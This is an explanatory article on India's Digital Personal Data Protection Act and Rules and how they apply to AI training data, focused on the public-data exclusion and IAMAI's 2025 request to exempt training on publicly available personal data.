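# IAMAI and India's data protection law: what the rules mean for AI training data

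## The law, the lobby group and why AI training is affected

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) is India's general law on handling digital information about people. Parliament enacted it in August 2023. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued the detailed rules, the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025 (DPDP Rules), in November 2025, and most of the duties on companies begin in May 2027. The Act has no provision on artificial intelligence, but it affects AI developers because they train models on large amounts of text and images, some of which are about identifiable people. The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), a trade body for digital businesses, has lobbied MeitY over the use of public personal data, the time companies get to comply and the limits on sending data abroad.

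### How people end up in training data

Developers gather much of their training material with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save copies. A crawler copies somebody's CV the same way it copies an encyclopedia article. Forum archives contain their users' names and opinions, contact pages contain phone numbers, and a school's photo gallery contains children's faces. Developers filter what they collect, typically to remove duplicates and offensive content, but many personal details remain.

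Outsiders can count those details only when a training set is open to inspection. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched the Pile, an open collection of text from web pages, forums, research papers and video subtitles. After checking a sample of their software's matches by hand, they estimated that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses and 278,000 North American phone numbers. They then took 483 verified items and gave models the words that came just before each one in the original document, to see whether the models would reproduce it. The largest model, Pythia-6.9b, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. Pythia-6.9b is small by current standards, and prompting it with the original text made recall easier, so the figure doesn't show how often commercial chatbots leak personal data. But it does mean that a model can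 retain personal data after its developer has deleted the training files.

Image collections have the same problem. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show people's CVs, and they also found credit card and passport numbers. The set's makers had used software to detect and blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it missed at least 100 million real faces. They add that the person in a picture may not have uploaded it or known that someone else did. This matters particularly in India, where the Act does not cover personal data made public by the person it concerns or by someone legally required to publish it.

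### Who and what the Act covers

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) opens with broad definitions. Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified from it or in connection with it, and data expressly includes opinions as well as facts. Processing is any wholly or partly automated operation on digital personal data, from collection and storage through use to erasure. Under these definitions, scraping a page that contains personal data, storing the copy and training a model on it each count as processing.

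The *data principal* is the person the data is about. The *data fiduciary* is whoever decides why and how to process the data, roughly equivalent to a controller in European law. If a start-up in Bengaluru scrapes a forum to train a chatbot, the start-up is the data fiduciary and every identifiable poster is a data principal. A contractor that handles data on the start-up's behalf is a *data processor*, and the start-up remains responsible for what the contractor does.

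The Act covers processing inside India and processing abroad in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. A foreign company that sells a chatbot to Indian users therefore cannot assume that the Act doesn't apply to model training done overseas.

### Consent, or a use on the list

Section 4 allows a data fiduciary to process personal data for any purpose that the law does not expressly forbid. AI training easily passes that test. But the fiduciary also needs either the data principal's consent or one of the "certain legitimate uses" in section 7.

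Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and the person must give it by a clear affirmative action. Silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The request must come with or after a notice that tells the person which data the company wants and for what purpose, how to withdraw consent, and how to complain. Rule 3 of the *DPDP Rules 2025* (2025) requires the notice to make sense without any other information from the company and to include an itemised description of the data. The company must offer the notice in English or any of the languages in the Eighth Schedule to the Constitution. In a dispute, the company must prove that it gave the notice and obtained consent.

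A parent must give verifiable consent for a child, meaning anyone under 18. A similar rule applies to a person with a disability who has a lawful guardian. The government has since clarified both requirements in an order covered in India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

Section 7 limits "legitimate uses" to a closed list, most of which concerns the state, court orders, medical emergencies, epidemics, disasters and employment. The entry closest to ordinary commerce covers data that a person has voluntarily given to a company for a specified purpose, as long as she has not objected. The statute's example is a pharmacy customer who gives her details and asks for a receipt by text message. A company that scrapes web pages can't rely on this entry, because the people whose data it collects did not give it to the company.

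The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has six grounds for processing personal data. One of them, "legitimate interests", lets an organisation use personal data without consent for its own purposes if the individual's interests and rights do not outweigh them. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, points out in *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* that the Indian Act has no such ground, and none for performing a contract either. A developer with no link to the people in its data therefore lacks the most obvious alternative to consent. The GDPR is stricter in another respect, because it has no general exclusion for public data. When the Forum wrote the paper, before MeitY had issued the Rules, European regulators were still debating whether scraping without consent could be lawful.

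### Why scrapers cannot simply ask

To get consent from each person in a scraped collection, a developer would first have to work out who they are. It may be unclear who owns an email address, and a face in a crowd usually comes with no name. The developer would then need a way to reach each person, which it doesn't have for most of them. Future of Privacy Forum calls it "practically impossible" to identify and contact people with whom the scraper has no established relationship. Putting names to anonymous faces would also require the developer to process even more personal data.

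Timing is another obstacle. Collecting data counts as processing it, so the developer must get consent before its crawler saves a page. But the developer doesn't know whose data the page contains until the crawler has fetched it, and can't write those people an itemised notice before then.

Opt-out tools do not fill the gap. Some dataset hosts let people search a collection and ask for their data to be removed, but Hong and colleagues observe that people must first know their data is there. On its face, an opt-out also falls short of the Indian Act, under which consent requires an affirmative act.

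Consent can still work for some AI training. A bank or telemedicine app that wants to fine-tune a model on its customers' records knows who they are and can show them a notice. Withdrawal of consent is harder to handle. When a customer withdraws, the company must stop processing her data within a reasonable time, although the withdrawal does not make the earlier training unlawful. The Act has no express rule on whether the company may keep running a model that has memorised some of her data.

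### Correction, erasure and complaints

Data principals can ask a company to correct, complete, update or erase their personal data. The government's explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), gives companies at most ninety days to deal with such requests. It presents these rights as belonging to individuals generally, but section 12 of the Act limits the right to correction and erasure to data that the company processes on the basis of consent, or that the person voluntarily provided under section 7.

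Someone whose details a developer scraped without asking never gave consent, so on the wording of section 12 she has no right to demand erasure. She can still bring a grievance to the company and, once she has exhausted that route, complain to the regulator that the company had no lawful ground for holding her data.

The regulator, the Data Protection Board of India, can inquire into breaches, summon witnesses, issue binding directions and impose fines. Appeals go to the country's telecom tribunal, and civil courts have no jurisdiction over matters within the Board's powers. The central government appoints the chairperson and members for renewable two-year terms, which is in tension with the Act's description of the Board as independent.

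The Board does not yet have a chairperson or members. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, but the appointments were still not final on 14 November, according to a ministry official cited in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The vacancy matters even before companies' main duties begin. Three lawyers at the Indian firm JSA, Singh, Inuganti and Sahay (2026), in *The practicalities of implementing India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act*, expect much of the guidance on the Act's ambiguous terms to come from the Board once it is running.

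### What a breach can cost

The Act's highest fine, up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion; a crore is ten million), is for failing to take reasonable security safeguards against a data breach. Failing to report a breach carries a fine of up to ₹200 crore, as does violating the special duties on children's data. The government can designate companies as "significant" data fiduciaries because of the volume or sensitivity of their data or the risks it carries. These companies have extra duties and face fines of up to ₹150 crore for neglecting them.

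A company that trains AI on personal data without a legal ground can be fined up to ₹50 crore (₹500 million), not the ₹250 crore that news coverage tends to lead with. Such training breaches section 4, which has no entry of its own in the schedule of penalties and so falls under "any other provision". The Board may impose a fine only if it finds the breach significant, and it must weigh factors such as the gravity of the breach and any gain the company made. The money goes to the government, not to the people whose data the company used.

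A large AI company could afford a ₹50 crore fine, but section 37 might be a greater threat. If the Board has fined a company at least twice and advises blocking, the central government can order internet providers and other intermediaries to block public access to the company's service in India.

Critics of the Act tend to worry more about the state than about companies. In *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, Anandan (2026) argues that the Act's exemptions for government bodies lack the safeguards of European law, and reports that the Supreme Court is considering a constitutional challenge to the exemptions.

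### IAMAI and how it lobbies

IAMAI is a not-for-profit association founded in 2004. In a submission to the telecom regulator, IAMAI (2024) said it had more than 600 Indian and multinational corporations as members, from established companies to start-ups, but the figure on its website is 540. The names on its home page include Netflix, the social media company ShareChat, the payments firm BharatPe and Yes Bank.

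IAMAI says the main job of its Public Policy Committee is to secure a policy and regulatory environment in which digital companies can grow, and it promises "a unified voice of the businesses it represents". It describes its aims as good for consumers as well as businesses, but its structure is a better guide to its priorities. Readers can reasonably treat its submissions as the case for industry, which may be right or wrong on the merits.

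IAMAI's members do not always agree, and they can put their disagreement on record. Two did so in August 2025, when IAMAI wrote to MeitY about AI training. The document noted that the telecom company Reliance Jio and the broadcaster Culver Max Entertainment held "divergent views", according to *IAMAI raises concerns over DPDP Act clause impacting AI model training* (Nagar, 2025). Nagar does not give their reasons.

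A submission is a written argument, usually with specific requests, and a formal consultation is one of several ways it can reach the ministry. Section 40 of the Act requires the government to publish draft rules before making them. It did so on 3 January 2025 and invited objections and suggestions, according to the opening of MeitY's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025). The Leaflet's *All you wanted to know about the Draft Digital Personal Data Protection* explains that people filed comments through the government's MyGov portal. The original deadline was 18 February, but AI CERTs, a training vendor, says that MeitY kept accepting comments until 5 March. The Press Information Bureau reports that the ministry received 6,915 inputs.

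MeitY also consults companies less formally. In January 2026 it emailed platforms about shortening the compliance period and gave them until 4 February to respond, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY seeks industry views on fast tracking DPDP Act rollout*. Another trade body, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), replied by letter to the ministry's top civil servant. IAMAI also replied, and a blog post by Hemen Parekh (2026) lists press headlines about its response.

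Section 40 does not oblige the ministry to adopt any suggestion. What it can grant also depends on the request. The government can change the Rules or use its existing powers of exemption by notification, but only Parliament can amend the Act. Three of IAMAI's submissions bear on AI developers:

- **March 2025:** comments on the draft DPDP Rules.
- **August 2025:** a request to exempt AI training on publicly available personal data.
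- **February 2026:** a request to keep the 18-month compliance period.

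## Which public personal data the Act leaves out

A developer that cannot get consent from the people whose data it scraped can still train on that data if the Act does not apply to it. Under section 3(c)(ii), the public-data exclusion, the Act excludes personal data if the person it is about made it public or caused it to be made public, or if someone else published it because a law in force in India required them to. In the illustration in India Code, the Act does not apply to personal data that a woman has put on social media while blogging her views.

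Where the exclusion applies, the developer has no duties under the Act. It does not need consent or have to give notice, and the Data Protection Board has no authority over its use of the data. Darugar and Rajkotwala pointed out in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act* (January 2026) that the exclusion has no limits on scale, purpose, duration or later use, and that the statute contains no explanation for it.

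The Act excludes publicly available personal data only if the data principal published it or the law required someone else to. A plumber who lists her mobile number on her own website has put the number outside the Act. If she keeps it private and a customer posts it in an angry review, the Act still covers it, even though a crawler can read both pages. A page can also contain both excluded and covered data. When a blogger writes about her divorce, the Act excludes the personal data she publishes about herself but still covers her husband's.

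### Hard cases

The exclusion clearly covers a person's own blog post, at least for what it reveals about its author. It clearly doesn't cover a leaked customer database, because the customers did not publish their details and no law obliged the hacker or the company to do so. It usually doesn't cover a news report that names someone either, because journalists, not their subjects, choose what to publish. If the subject gave an interview, though, a developer could argue that she caused her own remarks to become public.

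The Act also covers a photograph of someone that a friend posts online, unless the person pictured caused the friend to post it. The friend needs no permission, because the Act exempts processing by an individual for personal or domestic purposes, but a company that scrapes the friend's album has no such purpose. Someone who asks a friend to upload the picture has surely caused its publication, but it is unclear whether someone who smiles for the camera, knowing that the friend posts everything, has done so. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum, a law-school blog, notes that the Act does not say whether a passive role is enough or whether the person must intend the result.

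The exclusion applies to a published court record if a law required its publication. Ayush Sahay, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists court records, parliamentary debates and people's own posts as material that could fall outside the Act. That is probably right for much of this material. But a developer relying on the exclusion for a court record would have to identify the law that required publication, and there may not be one if the court uploaded the document merely for convenience.

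It is unsettled whether the exclusion still applies when the law requires a company to disclose a director's name in a public filing and a business-information site copies it. The site had no duty to publish the name, but the exclusion applies to the data itself, and nothing in its wording restores the Act's protection when a developer finds the same name on a different page. The better argument is that the exclusion covers the copied name but not anything the site has added, such as the director's personal phone number.

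It is less clear whether the Act leaves out a 15-year-old's public posts, because section 9 requires a parent's consent for anyone under 18. But section 3 makes no exception for children, and if the Act does not apply to a post, neither does section 9. Read literally, the Act would require a platform to get a parent's consent before opening the child's account, yet let a scraper copy the child's public posts without asking anyone.

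The opposing argument relies on the definition of data principal, which for a child "includes the parents or lawful guardian". It would be odd if a girl who can't consent alone to one company's use of her data could expose it to every company by posting it. This argument is persuasive as policy, but "includes" does not obviously mean that a parent must have approved the post, so this case is also unsettled.

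The Act also doesn't specify what happens when someone deletes a post after a developer has copied it. Shaharbanu and McDonald note in *Legality of data scraping under Indian law* that the Act doesn't address data that was once public and later became private, and Future of Privacy Forum raises the same doubt about data collected for training. One view is that the exclusion still applies, because the author did make the post public and deleting it doesn't change this. If the exclusion covers only data that is still public, a developer would need consent for a copy it made properly, perhaps after training the model, and it would rarely learn of the deletion.

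The last unsettled case is a profile that is public only because of the platform's default setting. The user entered the details but never chose to make them public. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in India* describes the exclusion as covering data "deliberately" made public, and on that reading the Act would still apply to such a profile. But the word "deliberately" is not in the statute, and a developer could argue that the user made the details public by filling in a public profile, whether or not she looked at the settings.

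### Why small sorting errors matter

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crawl produces one billion records, each mentioning an identifiable person. The exclusion applies to 600 million, and the Act covers the other 400 million. The developer writes software to discard the records the Act covers, but it wrongly keeps 1% of them. Four million records then enter the training set without consent or any other legal ground. An error rate of 0.1% would still let in 400,000.

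Even 1% is optimistic, because software can recognise a phone number by its format, but the format does not show who posted it or whether a law required them to. Checking the billion records by hand would take one person more than 300 years, working day and night at ten seconds a record. IAMAI complains that such checking is impractical, according to Lokmat Times' *IAMAI seeks amendment to use publicly available personal data for AI training* (2025).

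A developer can reduce the problem by choosing sources instead of sorting records. It might keep official gazettes and drop forums and photo-sharing sites. It would then lose a lot of useful text, including much that people wrote about themselves and that the Act would have let it use.

### How lawyers read the exclusion

Some Indian lawyers read the exclusion as a general permission. The law firm JSA (2024) wrote that the Act exempts publicly available data and so allows its "unrestricted use" for training AI models, including through scraping. In *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework*, Kazia and Kittane (2026) conclude that training datasets scraped from public web pages or public social media profiles fall outside the Act. They think this may give AI developers in India a competitive edge.

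Others read the exclusion narrowly. *How Does the DPDP Act Regulate AI Training and Automated Decision-Making*, by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, rejects a general exception for public data. Finding information on the internet does not establish that the exclusion applies, and the firm tells developers to assess their datasets source by source. Future of Privacy Forum agrees that the Act can still cover personal data on blogs, social media or public directories when someone other than the person it describes shared it.

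The narrow reading is better because the permissive reading leaves out half of the provision. Kazia and Kittane state the condition that the data principal or someone acting under law must have published the data, but then treat whole scraped datasets as meeting it. If Parliament had meant to exclude everything on the open web, it would not have needed to specify who must have published the data.

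The two camps would still agree about much of an actual crawl, because public profiles and personal blogs consist largely of what people say about themselves, and both readings let a developer use that part freely. Even the permissive lawyers see legal risk in scraping. JSA warns that it could infringe intellectual property, break a contract or amount to unauthorised access under other laws. The firm also worries about "invisible processing", in which people don't know what a company is doing with their data.

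### What the government has said

The government has taken a stricter line than either group. Niranjan Reddy, a member of the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, asked how the government prevents social media companies from misusing scraped public data to train AI, and how it ensures that users consent. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Web Scraping for Training AI Models* (2025) that the Information Technology Act, 2000 regulates the scraping of any publicly available user data, for AI training or any other purpose. He added that the DPDP Act requires organisations that scrape such data to obtain consent and respect individual rights.

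The parliamentary text is dated 7 February 2025, but Sahay dates the minister's statement to August 2024, as do Darugar and Rajkotwala. They may have the date wrong, or Prasada may have given a similar answer twice, since Sahay's account also refers to section 66 of the Information Technology Act, which the February text does not mention.

Prasada's reply never mentions section 3(c)(ii) and is hard to reconcile with it. The Act uses what a user posts about herself on social media as an example of data it does not cover, yet the minister told companies to get consent for it. Shaharbanu and McDonald call this a "fundamental contradiction". The reply would be correct if it were limited to public data that somebody else posted without a legal duty to do so, but Prasada spoke of publicly available user data in general, and a minister's answer can't amend an Act of Parliament in any case.

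The Information Technology Act may not protect the public personal data that the data protection law leaves out. Section 43 penalises unauthorised access to a computer system, but IAPP contributor Sahay argues that it does not address scraping pages that anyone can open.

Other official statements are inconsistent. In April 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a letter defending the Act against claims that it weakened India's Right to Information Act. The letter, quoted in Storyboard18's *Ashwini Vaishnaw refutes claims linking DPDP Act to RTI Act dilution*, relied on the exclusion for data that a law requires someone to publish, citing it as a safeguard for transparency. Prasada, his junior minister, had ignored that exclusion in his reply two months earlier. In December Vaishnaw told the lower house that anyone who uses an Indian citizen's personal data would have to obtain consent,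 according to The Tribune's *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law*.

The Home Ministry defended scraping by the state in evidence to a parliamentary committee that reported in March 2026. The Federal's *Web scraping of public data does not violate privacy, says Home Ministry* reports the ministry's argument that security agencies breach no one's privacy by scraping public pages and posts, because they do not collect personal data. That reasoning fails under the DPDP Act because a public post about an identifiable person is still personal data, even when the exclusion takes it outside the Act.

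MeitY could have used the DPDP Rules, which it issued nine months after Prasada's reply, to address the confusion, but they do not define "publicly available". Darugar and Rajkotwala add that the Rules do not cover platform defaults, scraping, cached copies, republication or whether people can withdraw their data from the public domain.

Darugar and Rajkotwala want the Data Protection Board to issue guidance that limits the exclusion to data people made public through a meaningful choice. They cite *Puttaswamy*, the Supreme Court's privacy judgment, which they read as holding that people keep a privacy interest in information others can see. If the Board and the courts interpreted the Act's ambiguous phrase this way, it would help people whose data became public through default settings or by accident, but not someone who knowingly published her own data. Darugar and Rajkotwala accept that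 only Parliament could impose real limits on training done entirely on excluded data.

### Mixed datasets

Few training sets contain only excluded data. A company might train a job-matching model on CVs that people posted themselves, then fine-tune it on applications that employers received in confidence. The Act does not govern the company's use of the public CVs, but it requires consent or a listed legitimate use for the applications, however small their share of the training data.

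Darugar and Rajkotwala call such cases "hybrid workflows" and speak of processing that "re-enters" the Act, though they say that re-entry is a description and not an established legal rule. The Act applied to the confidential applications from the start, so nothing left it and came back.

The Act has no express rule on inferences drawn from public data. A model could combine a woman's public posts about festivals, food and neighbourhoods to predict her religion. There is a good argument that the Act covers this prediction, even though it leaves out the posts themselves, because the prediction is data about an identifiable person and she did not publish it.

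Darugar and Rajkotwala argue that personal data cannot be meaningfully isolated or removed once a model has been trained on it. A company that discovers after training that it should not have used some personal data may therefore have to retrain the model. If it had recorded the source of each item, it could have left out the doubtful ones before training. King Stubb & Kasiva recommend keeping such records, including why the data was originally collected and any exemption the company relies on.

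### The research exemption

A developer might rely on section 17(2)(b) for personal data that the Act still covers. The section exempts processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics, provided that nobody uses the data to take "any decision specific to" a data principal and the processing follows standards set by the government.

Those standards are in the Second Schedule to the Rules, and Rule 16 exempts research processing that meets them. In King Stubb & Kasiva's summary, the processing must be lawful and limited to the personal data necessary for the work. The researcher must make reasonable efforts to keep the data complete, accurate and consistent, and meet requirements on retention, security and accountability.

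Before the Rules came out, the Future of Privacy Forum thought it was unclear whether private companies could use the exemption. Darugar and Rajkotwala find nothing in section 17(2)(b) that bars them, and a company that studies how often a model repeats phone numbers from its training data could have a good claim. A developer training a model for sale has a weaker claim, and calling the training "research" does not satisfy the conditions. Such a developer typically gathers as much varied text as possible, which is hard to reconcile with a limit to necessary data, and keeps using the model for many purposes long after anything resembling a research project has ended.

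It is uncertain how far the bar on decisions restricts AI training. Darugar and Rajkotwala would apply it to systems that score, rank, profile or recommend, even if a human makes the final choice, especially where the developer could foresee that use. On their reading, it would cover a lender that trains a model on old loan files to assess new applicants. The lender could argue that it makes no decision about the past borrowers whose files it used, but the phrase "a data principal" leaves unclear whether that is enough. A chatbot that explains grammar or writes code may not be used to make decisions about anyone, so its developer's main difficulty is showing that the training was necessary for research.

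Sahay describes a project with a better claim, in which a civic-tech research collective builds a multilingual model to answer questions about parliamentary debates and the debates that framed India's Constitution. Some of its transcripts may fall under the public-data exclusion because a law requires their publication. The recorded lectures it also wants to use may not qualify if a university or broadcaster posted them without the speaker's involvement. The collective could invoke the research exemption for those lectures if it takes only what it needs and meets the other standards. If it later licensed the model to a company screening job applicants, it would have to reconsider whether the exemption still applied.

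## IAMAI's request to exempt AI training

In August 2025 IAMAI asked MeitY for an amendment to the DPDP Act that would let companies use publicly available personal data to train AI models or fine-tune them (adjust a trained model with a smaller, chosen body of data). It accepted that an amendment might take time, so it also asked the government to exempt these companies from the Act in the meantime, under section 17(5).

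### How wide the exemption would be

In its interim request, which Nagar quotes from a copy of the submission, IAMAI asks that data fiduciaries be exempt from "the Act's provisions" if the processing is solely for training or fine-tuning and involves only publicly available personal data.

Several reports left out the second condition. According to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training* and PTI's wire story *Ambiguities in DPDP Act to publicly available data pose practical challenges*, the exemption would cover any company that processes personal data solely to train AI. Without the second condition, a hospital could train a model on its patients' records without asking them. The Free Press Journal's *Allow Publicly Available Personal Data For AI Use* quotes the same wording from a press release, so IAMAI itself seems to have dropped the condition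 when it summarised its submission.

Even with both conditions, the request is broad. The Act already excludes personal data that people made public themselves or that a law required someone to publish, so an exemption would matter only for public data that someone else posted without a legal duty, such as a photograph of a friend or a plumber's number in a review. The Act doesn't define "publicly available", so a stolen customer database that a hacker posted on an open website might qualify. The sentence Nagar quotes has no word such as "lawfully" to rule this out.

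The request is also hard to reconcile with the view of some Indian lawyers that scraped datasets fall outside the Act altogether, since IAMAI would have had little reason to ask for an exemption if they were right.

The word "solely" could limit how much the exemption helps IAMAI's own members. A company that crawls the web for both a search engine and a language model has two purposes, so its crawling might not qualify. If a finished chatbot gives a user someone's phone number, that disclosure is not training, so the developer would still need a legal ground for it.

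Reliance Jio and Culver Max Entertainment recorded their disagreement with the document as a whole, not with any specific request. Culver Max, as a broadcaster, might want to protect its programmes from scraping, apart from any concern about privacy, but that is a guess.

### What section 17(5) allows

Section 17(5), as India Code reproduces it, lets the central government declare by notification that any provision of the Act does not apply to a data fiduciary or a class of them. The government could exempt one company or every AI developer in India, from a single duty or all of them. The section sets no test for granting an exemption. It also doesn't mention purposes or types of data, so MeitY would have to write IAMAI's two conditions into the notification.

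The government must issue the notification "before expiry of five years" from the Act's commencement. Under section 1(2), commencement means the day the provision in question comes into force, which for section 17 is in May 2027, so the window closes in May 2032. The exemption itself lasts for whatever period the notification specifies, and the Act sets no maximum. Read literally, the Act would allow a notification issued in the last week to run for twenty years, although a court might well say that Parliament meant the power for a transitional period.

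The government's power to grant exemptions by notification under section 17(5) is subject to few checks. The government must publish drafts of rules, but not of these notifications. Section 41 requires it to lay rules and certain notifications before Parliament, but not those issued under section 17(5). Anandan counts this power among the Act's excessive exemptions and reports that it is part of the pending Supreme Court challenge.

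The government could probably issue the notification before section 17 takes effect. *The General Clauses Act, 1897* sets general rules for reading Indian statutes. Its section 22 lets the government issue "orders with respect to the application of the Act" as soon as Parliament has passed a law, though the orders have no effect until the law commences. An exemption concerns whether the data protection Act applies, so section 22 seems to cover it. However, section 22 mentions orders but not notifications, and section 21 lists the two separately, which suggests that section 22 may not cover notifications. The question has little practical importance because developers have no duties under the data protection Act before May 2027, so an early notification would only give them certainty.

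Inc42 reports that the National Payments Corporation of India, Google Pay, PhonePe and Amazon Pay had also asked for relief under the same section earlier that week.

### Checking who published what

IAMAI's main argument is that AI companies cannot feasibly determine whether people voluntarily made public all the data they train on. The Act does not separately require companies to determine this, although Business Today's *IAMAI seeks exemption for AI firms from certain data privacy rules* (2025) says it does. This makes little difference in practice, because a developer that wrongly relies on the public-data exclusion has processed personal data without a legal ground.

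IAMAI is right that the condition is difficult to apply. Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout* (2025) cites policy experts who also consider it extremely difficult to apply to mixed datasets scraped from the web.

The objection to IAMAI's request is that a developer who can't tell whether it may use something can leave it out. People whose details were posted by someone else did nothing to give up their protection, and it would be odd to remove it because a crawler can't tell them apart from people who posted their own. The Act also leaves some room for honest mistakes, since the Data Protection Board can fine only significant breaches. A developer that chose its sources carefully but still let in some phone numbers could reasonably argue for a small fine or none.

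IAMAI's best reply is that a decent case gives a business little to rely on when the Board that would hear it has no members. Leaving out every doubtful source also has drawbacks, which are likely to be greater for languages with less text online. For instance, the model for parliamentary debates that Sahay describes in IAPP's *Scraping public data in India* depends on regional-language recordings whose status is hard to establish.

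This argument supports some protection only for developers who take reasonable care, but IAMAI's exemption would treat those who take none the same way.

### Copies of official disclosures

IAMAI also points out that data published under a legal obligation may reappear elsewhere long afterwards. For example, a business-information site may copy a director's name from a public filing. When a crawler later finds the name on that site, the page may not show that it came from the filing.

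The better reading of the exclusion is that copying the name does not bring it back under the Act. The developer would then have to prove that the exclusion applies, which is easier than IAMAI suggests because the developer can compare the copy with the official register. A one-line amendment confirming that copies keep the status of the original would resolve most of the remaining difficulty.

But no such line exists yet, and IAMAI can fairly complain that its members carry the risk until one does. The register also won't help with every record. If an authority has since taken the original down, the developer may be unable to show that a law once required its publication. The person named may have good reasons to prefer that, for instance if the record concerned an old debt.

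### Start-ups and large companies

IAMAI says restrictions on public data would disproportionately burden start-ups and smaller companies. This is plausible, because reviewing sources costs about the same however many customers a company has. Sahay makes the related point that large firms can afford to license private datasets if public ones become too risky.

The exemption IAMAI requested would cover every data fiduciary that trains AI on public data, not only start-ups but also the largest multinationals, which have the computing power to take full advantage of it. The exemption might therefore leave start-ups no more competitive than before. IAMAI could reply that start-ups care more about being able to train at all than about whether bigger companies also benefit.

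The Act's existing provision for small companies doesn't solve this problem. Section 17(3) lets the government exempt chosen data fiduciaries, including recognised start-ups, from the duty to give notice and from some duties on accuracy, retention and access. But they would still need consent or another legal ground, which a scraper lacks. Section 17(5) could lift that requirement. Sahay suggests using it to temporarily relieve start-ups and researchers of certain obligations, provided they keep reasonable security safeguards and respect purpose limits. That proposal fits the start-up argument much better than IAMAI's own request does.

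### The comparison with the United States and China

IAMAI told MeitY that the United States and China had made "a concerted effort" to minimise the burden of data protection on AI businesses, and that Indian companies might become less competitive. Sahay, also writing about AI and public data, instead contrasts deregulation in the United States with "tight controls" in China.

China's Personal Information Protection Law allows companies to use some public data without consent. Future of Privacy Forum explains that Article 13 covers data that the individual disclosed or that someone else lawfully disclosed. The second category is wider than its Indian equivalent, which covers only data that someone had a legal duty to publish. A news report about a person could qualify in China but usually would not in India. However, Chinese law still applies after the developer has collected the data. The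 processing must stay within a reasonable scope and balance the person's rights and interests against the public interest. Indian law sets no such limits on data within its exclusion.

The United States is a better example for IAMAI. It had no general federal privacy statute when IAMAI wrote. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the best-known state law, excludes information that a business reasonably believes the consumer or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the public. This exclusion covers most news coverage. It also addresses the checking problem, since a reasonable belief is enough even if it is wrong.

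IAMAI did not mention places with stricter rules. In Singapore, companies need no consent for publicly available data, but Future of Privacy Forum notes that their other data protection duties still apply. Canada exempts public information only in circumstances that regulations specify. The EU's GDPR offers legitimate interests as an alternative to consent, but it requires companies to notify people when they obtain their data from another source, whether or not the data is public, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

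India's law is stricter than those of some competitors on data posted by third parties, but looser than almost all of them on data people posted themselves. Kazia and Kittane overstate the competitive advantage this gives Indian developers, but their argument helps correct IAMAI's account.

The competitiveness argument is stronger for companies that export. A start-up that trains in Bengaluru and sells only in Europe must comply with the Act because it processes the data in India. A Californian rival that also sells only in Europe can scrape the same Indian web pages without falling under the Act, because it offers nothing to people in India. This puts Indian exporters at a real disadvantage, but the disadvantage disappears in the Indian market, where the Act also covers foreign companies' processing.

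### What people would lose

Privacy critics objected quickly. In *IAMAI Bats For DPDP Act’s Exemption For AI Training*, published by the technology policy site MediaNama, Bansal (2025) wrote that the demand "raises serious concerns" and that presenting it as a matter of national competitiveness avoids deeper questions.

IAMAI asks for an exemption from the whole Act, but all four of its arguments are about the difficulty of finding a legal ground for using public data. IAMAI doesn't explain why a developer shouldn't have to keep its copy secure, tell people when hackers steal it, or answer complaints. An exemption from "the Act's provisions" would remove those duties along with the consent requirement and the special protections for children. By contrast, section 17(1) relaxes the Act for courts and for the investigation of crime but keeps the duty to take reasonable security safeguards.

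Consent matters most to the people this exemption would affect, since by definition they did not publish the data themselves and no law required anyone else to publish it. The critics' point about erasure needs qualifying, because section 12 gives these people no right to erasure even now. They would, however, lose the chance to complain to the Board.

The effects of an interim exemption may also be impossible to undo. The government could revoke the notification at any time, but a company could go on selling a model it had trained during the exemption, including any phone numbers the model had memorised.

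IAMAI could answer that developers generally have no interest in the individuals in their data. They want to teach a model how people write, and one name among billions of words makes little difference to anybody. That is probably true for most people, but it doesn't help someone whose address a stranger posted to harass her. It also doesn't explain why the requested exemption has no conditions. The research exemption does have them, as Darugar and Rajkotwala point out in Law School Policy Review (2026). A narrower notification could lift the consent requirement for lawfully published data while keeping the rules on security, breach reporting and complaints. This would meet most of IAMAI's practical objections and give critics less to object to.

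### What the government did

As far as the public record shows, the government had granted neither of IAMAI's requests by early December 2026. MeitY issued the DPDP Rules three months after the submission without adding anything on scraped training data. As of September 2026, Mynd Solution's *Notifications, corrigenda and official documents*, a compliance vendor's list of official instruments, showed no later exemption for AI training. India Briefing noted that month that the public-data exclusion still had no separate rule for AI training datasets. MeitY published AI governance guidelines in November 2025, but guidelines cannot suspend an Act of Parliament.

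The government has since shown some willingness to amend the Act for journalists. News publishers fear that it will obstruct investigative reporting. In November 2026 an unnamed government source said "we are very open-minded on this", according to The Hitavada's *Newsrooms, journalists not covered under DPDP Act, say Govt sources* (2026). IAMAI could use an amending bill for journalists to press its own request again.

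For AI, MeitY has focused on controlled sharing of non-public data. On 30 October 2026 its top civil servant, S. Krishnan, launched a handbook for the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training. MeitY developed this draft framework with the iSPIRT Foundation, a technology think tank, for training models on data held by hospitals, banks and public agencies. According to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026), the institution and the developer would agree on terms in a machine-readable electronic contract, and training would take place in a secure environment, so the developer would never receive the raw data.

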